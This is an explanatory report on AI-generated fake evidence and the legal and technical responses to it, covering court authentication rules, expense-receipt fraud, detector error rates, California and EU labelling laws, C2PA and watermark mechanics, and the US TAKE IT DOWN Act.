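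The case is weak evidence of how often judges catch fakes, since this one was clumsy and nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed. But in *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in Texas, a confidential informant gave prosecutors fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. The fabrication came to light in January 2026, when the informant faced sentencing for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has established whether AI produced the material. The harm to the innocent person would have been the same if the informant had used ordinary editing software.

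### An honest label at a sentencing

In 2026, an Arizona appeals court threw out a sentence because the judge had relied on an unreliable AI-generated video, even though the video disclosed that it was made with AI. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI version of her brother spoke about forgiveness. It began by explaining that it was "recreated through AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). The judge sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. The appeals court's ruling, on 30 September 2026, upheld his manslaughter conviction.

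The judge knew from the label where the pictures came from, but the label couldn't show that Pelkey would have said those words, although the figure called itself "a true representation" of him. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that his sister maintains "Chris' sentiment does not change". She may well be right, and she could have described his views in her own voice. But the appeals court thought the video carried undue emotional weight, a harm that depends on how the video is used and that no label prevents.

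### Receipts for about a hundred dollars

Most figures on AI-generated documents in everyday claims come from companies that sell expense-checking software, which have an interest in making the problem look large. One of them, AppZen, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025) reports that the proportion was about 14% in September 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that it was 70.8% by mid-May 2026.

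The last figure is a share of detected fakes, not of all receipts. According to CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder says fakes are still "an extremely small percentage" of what employees submit. The company caught 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The receipts totaled $148,143, or about $101 each. The co-founder thinks people choose such amounts because many companies automatically approve claims below a set limit.

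Better detection may account for part of the rise. SAP Concur's *Fake Receipts 2.0* advertises an AI auditing tool that finds about 18 times as many suspected AI receipts as the company's earlier checks, which looked only for known online receipt generators. In Skift's *Business Travel Faces a Deluge of AI-Generated Expense Fraud* (2025), SAP Concur says it has flagged about 1% of receipts as potentially AI-generated, but those receipts are not necessarily fake. If the tool wrongly flagged one genuine receipt in 200, about half of its flags would be mistakes.

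A survey for Emburse, another seller of expense software, suggests that the practice is much more common. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* reports that 34% of 2,000 business professionals in the US and UK admitted using AI to make a fake receipt. If that is accurate, AppZen has caught very few of the people who do this. But some of the 34% may have spent the money they claimed. In PYMNTS's figures, about three times as many people invented a purchase as recreated a lost receipt.

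These companies check receipts, so their figures do not measure how many people send insurers or online shops generated photographs of dented cars and broken goods.

### What a developer would have to erase

Each of these false records shows something ordinary, and somebody can want the same picture for an honest reason.

| Picture | Honest use | False claim | What could expose the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
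| A restaurant receipt | A film prop, or a sample for testing expense software | "I paid for this dinner" | The card statement or the restaurant's records |
| A dented car | A road-safety leaflet | "This happened to my car on Tuesday" | An inspection of the car |
| A person talking to the camera | A training video with an invented presenter | "This is our witness" | Questions to the witness |

The person who files the picture makes the false claim, which may appear only on a form or in a covering email. A video model that could not generate a person talking to the camera would be of little use.

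Receipts are the best candidate for erasure. Realistic ones have fewer innocent uses than cars or faces, so by the earlier harmful-share calculation a developer might lose little by removing them, but would probably gain little too. CTMfile notes that people made fake receipts from templates before they used AI, and they could return to that method. Someone can also upload a genuine receipt to an AI image editor and have it change the total. The user then supplies the receipt, as Grok's users supplied the women's faces. For a hosted service, refusing to alter the amounts on uploaded receipts would be a more useful safeguard, though it wouldn't stop people from using templates.

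In Mendones, erasing Haas's likeness from an image model would almost certainly have achieved nothing, because the model is unlikely to have learned a private witness's face. Erasure also can't stop a driver from using a real photograph of last year's dent to support a new claim.

### Checking the claim

US courts already require *authentication*. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), the party offering an item must provide enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and a witness who recognises the scene in a photo or video can usually meet it. Courts can also ask about the *chain of custody*, a record of who has held an item since its creation. A gap in the chain shows when someone could have tampered with the item, though it doesn't prove that anyone did.

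Many states have similar rules. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it and couldn't trace the file's history. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough to authenticate the video, even though no witness had seen the recorded events or could explain how the recording was made.

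More simply, an employer can match a receipt to a card payment or ask the restaurant whether the sale took place. Checking every $101 claim may cost more than it saves, but checking a random sample can deter people who cheat repeatedly. If an employer checks 5% of small claims, and a check always exposes a fake, somebody who submits one fake a month has a *1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%* chance of getting caught within a year. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will get a forbidden image out of a filtered model.

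People who submit fabricated evidence risk having their lawsuit dismissed or losing their job, which is a far greater loss than what the fake is likely to gain them. But this threat deters them only if they expect somebody to check.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Checking a claim takes time, so a court or company might prefer to run each file through software that detects AI-generated content. The chance that a flagged file is actually fake depends on what share of all the files are fake.

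Suppose that 1% of exhibits are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and clears 95% of genuine exhibits. Out of 10,000 exhibits, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine ones, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged exhibits are fake, or about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of fakes, *s* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged,

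*chance that a flagged item is fake = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)*

| Share of exhibits that are fake | Fake, if flagged | Fake, if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

A flag from the same detector is therefore much more informative when somebody already has good reason to doubt the exhibit, such as a video from a witness nobody can contact, than when the exhibit is one of a thousand routine security recordings.

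The 90% and 95% are assumptions, and real detectors may do worse on pictures from new generators. *Deepfakes in Court* (2024) called detection technologies unreliable and biased, and concluded that no foolproof method existed for text, audio, video or images. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told US rule-makers in October 2026 that she doesn't expect there to be a scientific method of detecting AI images in the future. Anderson also works on provenance standards, the main alternative to detection, so her employer has a stake in the matter, although it also has little to gain from saying that nobody can recognise images made with its products.

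People do worse than the detector in the example above. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 items as authentic or AI-generated. Their accuracy was no better than chance for images and audio, and worse than chance for video and text. Legal training didn't help, and participants were most confident about the type of media they judged worst. If someone in the example flags half of the fakes and half of the genuine exhibits, a flagged exhibit still has a 1% chance of being fake.

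The participants had only the files, whereas Kolakowski could use metadata, question the plaintiffs and compare the videos with other footage. The study is therefore stronger evidence against judging a file by eye than against courts' ability to detect lies.

### Two draft rules for federal courts

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the evidence rules of US federal courts, has drafted two rules on AI. Only draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system.

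| | Proposed Rule 707 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the AI's conclusion reliable? | Is the item a fabrication? |
| Example | A facial recognition match | A fake video of a witness |
| When it applies | A party offers the result without an expert | A party presents evidence that generative AI fabricated the item |
| What the party offering the evidence must show | Sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied | The item is more likely than not authentic |

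Rule 702 already requires an expert witness who relies on an AI system to use reliable methods. The committee worries about a witness who merely "pressed the button" and can't explain how the program works. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to evidence presented by such a witness. The May 2026 version would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system to the judge, but other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough in exceptional cases.

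This rule wouldn't have applied to the Mendones videos, which the plaintiffs offered as recordings of real people. It could apply to a deepfake detector's result, which is a conclusion generated by an AI system, if a party wanted to show that result to a jury without an expert. A judge deciding only whether to admit an exhibit has more freedom, because most evidence rules don't apply to that decision.

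Supporters of Rule 707 include the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argues that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standards (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that courts already receive AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the ACLU also wanted to require an expert, because manufacturers have every reason to exaggerate a tool's accuracy in their own documents.

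LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because existing rules on experts can handle computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation warns in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the wording would encourage unreliable evidence. Some critics feared that the rule would let parties use AI without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is a good response to that fear, though the later requirement for an expert is a better one.

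Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who alleges a deepfake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who vouches for the item would not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may sincerely believe a convincing fake is real.

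The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight involve something a person could see or hear in the item itself.

The law professor Rebecca Delfino (2025) argues for a new rule because witnesses and metadata may not reveal AI manipulation. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn would not raise the standard. She argues that lawyers can already challenge an item's provenance or chain of custody, and that few deepfakes have reached federal courts (summarised in Starling Lab, 2026).

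A January 2026 survey of federal judges supports her on the numbers. Esquire Solutions reports that only 15 of the 931 respondents had seen a party challenge audiovisual evidence as a deepfake. Among judges who had never seen a challenge, 55% favoured changing the rules, compared with five of the 15 who had. But the survey couldn't count fakes that nobody challenged, and it left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

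The first step would probably change little, since 82% of the judges without experience of a challenge would already demand some initial evidence before looking further. The second step would make a bigger difference because it raises the standard for an item under serious suspicion. But the draft relies on the other party to raise that suspicion, and the person targeted by a fake may not be able to afford an expert. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the second step easier to trigger by asking the challenger only for a specific reason to believe that AI made or altered the item.

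Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but in May 2026 it decided to revise the text and consult experts instead of advancing it. At that point, any version was more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee thought a deepfake rule wasn't yet necessary, but kept a draft of Rule 901(c) ready in case that changed. It heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* then described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

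### When someone calls real evidence fake

As people become more aware that AI can fake recordings, real ones become easier to dismiss. Lawyers call this the *liar's dividend*. A defendant can claim that a genuine recording is fake without using AI, so no change to a model can stop him. In the Authentication Illusion study, participants were too ready to dismiss genuine videos as fabricated, which suggests that some jurors would believe him.

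In *Amyda*, the defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court rejected the argument. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that an Ontario court also rejected a party's unsupported claims about police body-camera footage in *R. v. Medow*. Mitchell, a law student at Berkeley, by contrast describes a trial over the January 6 riot at the US Capitol in which the judge let the defence ask an FBI agent whether AI had manipulated a video, even though the defence had no support for the suggestion.

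US judges can already exclude evidence that would merely confuse a jury about whether to trust anything. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites a 2019 appeal over a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages. The court approved excluding it because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

Detectors could increase the liar's dividend. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine video could try five detectors and mention only the one that flags it. If each wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. A judge should therefore ask how many detectors the party tried.

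A stricter standard of authentication could also help liars. A signed record from the camera would be good evidence that a video is genuine, but the woman in *Amyda* had no way to get one, because the person who filmed her had the device. If the court had required a complete file history, it would have excluded the video of her abuse.

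## Labels and watermarks in California's election laws and the EU's marking duty

A voter who sees a doubtful video on a phone usually can't question the person who presented it, as a court can, so some lawmakers want a label on the video, or in the post around it, disclosing that AI made the video. An accurate label would have exposed the fake news report in the car-crash example, but the effect of a label on a joke is harder to predict.

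### A parody of Kamala Harris

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign video for Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president and a candidate for president. In it, an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk then shared the video without repeating the label, as the Associated Press reported at the time. The same video therefore reached some people with the parody label and others without it.

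California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed two laws on election deepfakes on 17 September. Kohls sued the same day, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Musk's company X later filed their own lawsuits.

One law, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The other, AB 2839, applied to the people who post. It barred them from knowingly and maliciously distributing any digitally created or altered picture or recording that showed a candidate doing or saying something the candidate hadn't, if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record and it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Similar rules protected election officials and voting equipment.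 The ban on fakes of candidates ran for the 120 days before an election, and the other bans continued for 60 days after it.

The law exempted satire and parody only if they included a disclaimer that the content was digitally manipulated. It set the disclaimer's format, and in many videos the disclaimer would have filled the screen, according to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), a report on a conservative blog. Anyone who received an unlabelled fake could sue, even over a repost.

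### California's defence

California's strongest example was a phone call in January 2024, in which thousands of New Hampshire voters heard what sounded like President Biden urging them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had paid for the fake, which seemed to come from the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Bonta, Binsacca and Liska, 2025) argues that such fakes can keep people from voting and make them distrust the result. An expert for California said the fakes spread too fast for governments to correct.

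They also deny that AB 2839 made the government a judge of political truth. They argue that the law applied only when somebody presented an invented event as real, and that whether a candidate said certain words is a plain question of fact. In their view, the law didn't cover ordinary parody, because parody doesn't pass itself off as an authentic record.

Their examples show how hard it is to apply that distinction. They list the New Hampshire call alongside a video of President Trump kissing Musk's feet, which somebody played on television screens in a government cafeteria. The call worked only if voters believed it, but the video would have mocked both men just as well if everyone in the cafeteria knew it was fake.

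### Why the laws failed in the trial court

Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that he found it in conflict with Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The ruling didn't depend on whether AB 2655 treated satire fairly.

He struck down AB 2839 on 29 August under the First Amendment. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) applies strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US free speech law. The state must have a compelling interest and must pursue it by the means that restrict speech least. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but he found several faults with the means:

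- The law punished fakes that harmed a candidate and ignored fakes that flattered one, so it favoured some viewpoints over others.
- It required only that harm was "reasonably likely", whereas laws on fraud and defamation usually require somebody to have suffered it.
- It let almost anyone sue, which invited malicious lawsuits against satirists.
- California hadn't shown that milder measures would fail, such as fact-checking, public education, or a ban limited to false information about when and how to vote.

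The state had argued that satirists could add the disclaimer. Mendez replied that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke the law.

The vagueness finding is hard to dispute, since Newsom had singled out that video when he called for the law. The court's confidence in fact-checking is less convincing, because nobody can attach a correction to a phone call that each voter hears alone, as users of X can to a public post. Kohls had also labelled his video voluntarily, apparently without ruining it for his followers, which suggests that the size of a label matters more to a joke than its presence. Still, a narrower law against impersonating a candidate to keep people from voting would probably have been enough for the New Hampshire call. It would cover the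 consultant but not Kohls, because it would depend on what the speaker did with the voice.

California appealed on 19 September 2025. It filed its opening brief in January 2026, and its opponents answered in March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes arguments from that answer about AB 2655, and its page lists no decision by the appeals court.

### The EU's two duties

The EU also requires labels, but it divides the duty between the companies that make AI tools (providers) and those who use them professionally (deployers). Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark what their systems generate in a form that software can read, and must make the mark detectable. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Deployers must tell people when they show them a deepfake. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's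 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. A deepfake must resemble a real person, object, place or event, and must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "real" broadly. A picture of a person who doesn't exist can count because such a person plausibly could exist, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count.

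Whether something falsely appears authentic depends on who will see it and where. The deployer has to consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, including any children, elderly people or others who know little about AI. If a picture would mislead that part of the audience, it can be a deepfake even if everyone else would recognise it as fake. But a company that puts a picture in a staff newsletter needn't plan for strangers who later see it elsewhere. The same photorealistic image can therefore be a deepfake on a public website but not in a setting where nobody expects it to show real events, so a classifier that receives only the image can't apply this definition.

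Deployers have a lighter duty for deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. They must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Satire has to be evident to the people who see it, from its style, its setting or what they expect in that setting. The Commission's examples include a picture that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary rule applies.

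| | California's AB 2839 | Article 50 on deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to disclose | Anyone who posted | Professional users of AI |
| When | Around elections | At any time |
| Who must be likely to believe the fake | A reasonable person | The foreseeable audience, including its more vulnerable members |
| Satire | Lawful with a disclaimer in a set format | Lawful with a disclosure that doesn't spoil it |
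| Who could enforce it | The state and anyone who received the fake | Public authorities |

Kohls would probably count as a professional if his videos came under EU law, because his lawyers say he depends on his online audience for a living. The guidelines also cover foreign deployers who post deepfakes on the open internet. He might have to disclose the imitation, but he could do it discreetly if the videos were evidently jokes.

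Article 50 wouldn't require Musk to keep the label on his repost, because somebody who only passes on another person's deepfake isn't a deployer. Private individuals are exempt too, even when they make deepfakes themselves and post them on social media. The hoaxer and the smearer in the car-crash example might therefore have no duty to label anything, unless they were acting professionally. The providers of the tools they use must still add a machine-readable mark, which is most important in cases like these because a visible label is least likely.

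### The Code of Practice

A company can show that it complies with Article 50 by following a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in June 2026. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, ask providers to put two marks in each image, video or sound recording: a digitally signed record in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark in the content itself. They ask for both because each has a weakness. The record can hold precise information, but it often disappears when somebody copies or re-uploads the file, as Mondaq explains. The watermark is harder to remove but holds much less information.

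Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. Fact-checkers now have to upload a suspicious picture to each company's detector in turn, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use.

The Code's icons for visible labels combine "AI" with "generated" or "modified". In tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood icons with a written word better than those without one. An ordinary deepfake should have the label embedded in the picture or in an overlay that appears to be part of it. For evident satire, the label can go beside the frame, in the credits or in an exhibition leaflet.

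That is a reasonable concession to satirists, but it brings back the problem with the Harris video, because a label beside the frame is lost when somebody saves the video and reposts it. A label embedded in the video is more likely to remain after reposting, but it is also more likely to interfere with the joke.

### How a signed record works

The Code doesn't name a standard for signed records, but IPTC considers C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) the only technology that meets the requirements. C2PA works somewhat like a tamper-evident seal with a note attached. Suppose a film-maker generates the crash picture, adds rain in an editing program and sends the result to a newspaper.

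1. **Creation.** The generator writes a set of statements, such as the name of the tool and the fact that AI made the picture. It also calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that depends on every part of the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. **Signing.** The generator's software combines the statements and the hash into a claim, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds. It attaches the signature and a certificate that identifies the company. The whole package, called a manifest, goes into the file.
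3. **Editing.** The editing program checks the first manifest and keeps it as a record of the source picture. It then writes a second manifest, which lists the added rain and includes a hash of the new version, and signs it with its own key.
4. **Verification.** The newspaper's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted organisations. If everything matches, the newspaper can see both steps in the picture's history.

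In symbols, the signer produces

*s = Sign(private key, claim)*

and anyone can check whether

*Verify(public key, claim, s) = True*

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce an *s* that passes this check, so a hoaxer can't change "made with AI" to "taken by a camera" and keep a valid signature from the generator's company.

The newspaper learns that the holder of a certain key vouched for certain statements about this exact file, but it still has to decide whether to believe the signer. A camera working as intended could sign a photograph of a staged crash or of a generated picture on a screen. The record can still expose some lies that don't involve AI. If a driver claims that a dent happened on Tuesday, but a photograph of the dent has a trustworthy signed time from last year, the claim is false.

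The chain also depends on each program in it. If the film-maker's editing program didn't support C2PA, it might drop the manifest or leave one whose hash no longer matched. Verification would then fail even though nobody had been dishonest.

### How a watermark works

A watermark survives the loss of metadata because it consists of small changes to the picture itself. Many commercial systems use neural networks to add and find these changes, but a simpler scheme illustrates the statistics.

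Take a grey picture of 250,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A secret key generates a random-looking pattern *w*, which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. To embed the mark, the software adds a faint copy of the pattern:

*marked pixel = original pixel + a × w*

With *a* at 1, each pixel becomes one step brighter or darker, which nobody would notice. To look for the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's *w*, and averages over all *n* pixels:

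*score = (1 / n) × Σ w × (pixel − average brightness)*

In an unmarked picture, the pattern is unrelated to the brightness, so the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the score is close to 0. In a marked picture, every pixel contributes a little in the same direction, so the score is close to *a*. Chance variation around these values is typically *σ / √n*, where *σ* measures how much brightness varies across the picture. If *σ* is 50, the variation is 50 / 500 = 0.1. The marked picture's score of 1 is therefore ten times the typical chance variation, although the mark is far too faint to see.

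The detector needs a threshold. If it reports a mark whenever the score exceeds five times the chance variation, it wrongly flags about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million. Ordinary processing, such as compression, may weaken the pattern, with these effects:

| Strength of the pattern that remains | Average score, in units of chance variation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
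| 60% | 6 | 84% |
| 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 40% | 4 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold to three would raise the last figure from 16% to 84%. But the detector would then wrongly flag about one in 740 unmarked pictures, so a news agency that checked a million genuine photographs would get about 1,350 false alarms. At the higher threshold it would probably get none. General AI detectors, which courts might use, have a much worse trade-off because they can't rely on a pattern that somebody deliberately added, as the watermark detector does.

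A detector for one company's mark can't recognise pictures from a generator that never added it. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says that Google, which developed the SynthID watermark, is working with other companies, including Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI. Open-weight models are harder to cover. Providers of open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but the guidelines exempt anyone who releases only a component, such as a model. A user who runs the model at home may be able to skip the step that adds the mark.

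### Whether marks survive and platforms show them

Watermarks survive ordinary processing more easily than deliberate attacks. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) examined deliberate attacks on seven image watermarks. After the attack, the detector for the most resistant scheme found the mark in only 43% of pictures. Determined attackers are a minority, and this result doesn't measure how often marks survive everyday sharing. But someone planning a fraud has more reason than most people to remove the mark.

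The Code requires companies to test their marks against ordinary processing, including screenshots and printing, and against attempts to remove or copy them. It calls for low error rates but sets no figure. Companies may use their own benchmarks until the field agrees on common ones, so results from different companies may be hard to compare.

A surviving mark helps viewers only if somebody shows it to them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to find out. In a larger audit the same month, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them.

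Both tests came before the EU's duty took effect. Better marking by providers should make it easier for platforms to label content, but won't necessarily lead them to do so. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people see them, although Article 50 doesn't require this of a company that only distributes other people's content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks from their services and lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one possible measure, but the 2025 results suggest that voters can't count on seeing these labels.

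### What a mark proves

A valid mark is evidence of where a file came from, so it can correct a false claim about the file's origin, such as when someone presents a generated picture as a news photograph. It is much less useful when the harm doesn't depend on that claim.

| Use of a generated picture or recording | What a visible, honest mark would do |
|---|---|
| Crash picture posted as news | Correct the false belief |
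| Crash picture sent to an insurer | Expose the fraud, if the insurer checks |
| Fake call from a candidate | Expose the impersonation, if voters hear the disclosure |
| Parody of a candidate | Reassure viewers who missed the joke, and perhaps weaken it |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | Leave the lack of consent unchanged |

The last row shows the clearest limit of labelling, as Jess Asato's complaint about Grok illustrates. The drafters of the EU rules recognise this limit. Bontcheva and colleagues state that a label doesn't exempt anyone from laws requiring the consent of the person depicted, and the European Commission adds that a labelled deepfake can still be illegal. Accordingly, the EU's ban on undressing tools has no exception for accurately labelled images.

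Marks can also make people doubt real events. Article 50 covers edited photographs as well as wholly generated ones, so a mark on a picture of a real crash may mean only that somebody used AI to remove a bystander. The EU's "modified" icon helps, especially with an explanation of what changed. A forged mark would be worse. If somebody copied a generator's watermark onto a genuine photograph of police violence, officials could cite the detector's result to dismiss the photograph as fake. This is one reason the Code requires companies to test for copying.

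A missing mark is weak evidence that a file is authentic. Suppose that half the videos in a feed are AI-generated, and that the platform labels 30% of those and never labels a real one. Of every 100 videos, 15 have a label, and the other 85 include 35 that AI made. An unlabelled video then has a 41% chance of being AI-generated, only slightly lower than the 50% chance before checking for a label. If the platform labelled 90% of AI videos, the chance would fall to 9%. Viewers might then reasonably trust unlabelled videos more, which would make the remaining fakes more persuasive.

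A missing record is more informative where honest people can easily supply one. An insurer could ask customers to photograph damage in its own app, which would sign each picture as it was taken, and look more closely at claims without a signed picture. A newspaper could ask the same of its staff photographers, but it would be unfair to ask it of a passer-by with an old phone.

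## Removing intimate images after they are published

Even when a sexual picture is labelled as fake, only the woman in it can say whether she agreed to its publication. No generator has that information, since a user without her permission has no reason to admit it, and she may not know that anyone has asked for the picture. Once the picture is online, she can report it, and her report supplies the missing part of *k*. Nobody has to predict whether the user will publish it, because he already has. People can make false reports, so her word isn't proof, but it is better evidence about consent than anything the generator receives.

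### Publishing as a crime

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people online. It covers authentic images and "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic image of the same individual. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the criminal provisions took effect immediately.

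To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the person depicted did not consent to the publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm.

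For authentic pictures, the first condition prosecutors must show is that the publisher knew, or should have known, that someone took or obtained the picture in circumstances where its subject could reasonably expect privacy. A forgery may have no such circumstances because the scene never happened, so Congress made consent to publication the test for forgeries.

Consent under the Act must be "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", and free from force, fraud and coercion. A woman who agrees to the making of a picture, or sends one to her boyfriend, has not agreed to its publication. The Act applies once a man publishes a sexual deepfake or threatens to. It doesn't punish him for making one and keeping it to himself, although on Benn's view that already wrongs the woman.

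The definition of a forgery may also leave a gap, because a publisher who puts a large "made with AI" label across the picture could argue that a reasonable person would no longer mistake it for an authentic one.

Consent and public concern are irrelevant when the person depicted is under 18. Prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. Separate laws apply to images that count as child pornography. The Act's maximum sentence is two years in prison for publishing images of adults and three years for images of minors.

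### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host their users' content have also had to remove intimate images on request, as has any site that regularly publishes non-consensual ones. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act and says the duty covers social media, messaging and gaming platforms. Congress excluded email and internet access providers, along with most sites that choose their own content.

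The person depicted, or someone she authorises, must send a signed request with enough information to find the picture and contact her. She must state that she believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, says it is unclear which efforts are reasonable. The requirement also arguably excludes cropped copies, because they aren't identical.

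Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* argues that nobody should have to create an account or look at the picture again to request its removal. People also have to find the right form, and Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* cites a review which found that adverts for paid removal services can push platforms' own forms down the search results.

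### The first prosecutions and warnings

The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The agency wrote to at least 15 leading companies before the deadline. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, because they seemed to have no process for requesting removal. The letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken the law. The laws on undressing tools in Minnesota and the EU suit such sites better than a removal process does, since a user can make another picture as soon as the first is removed.

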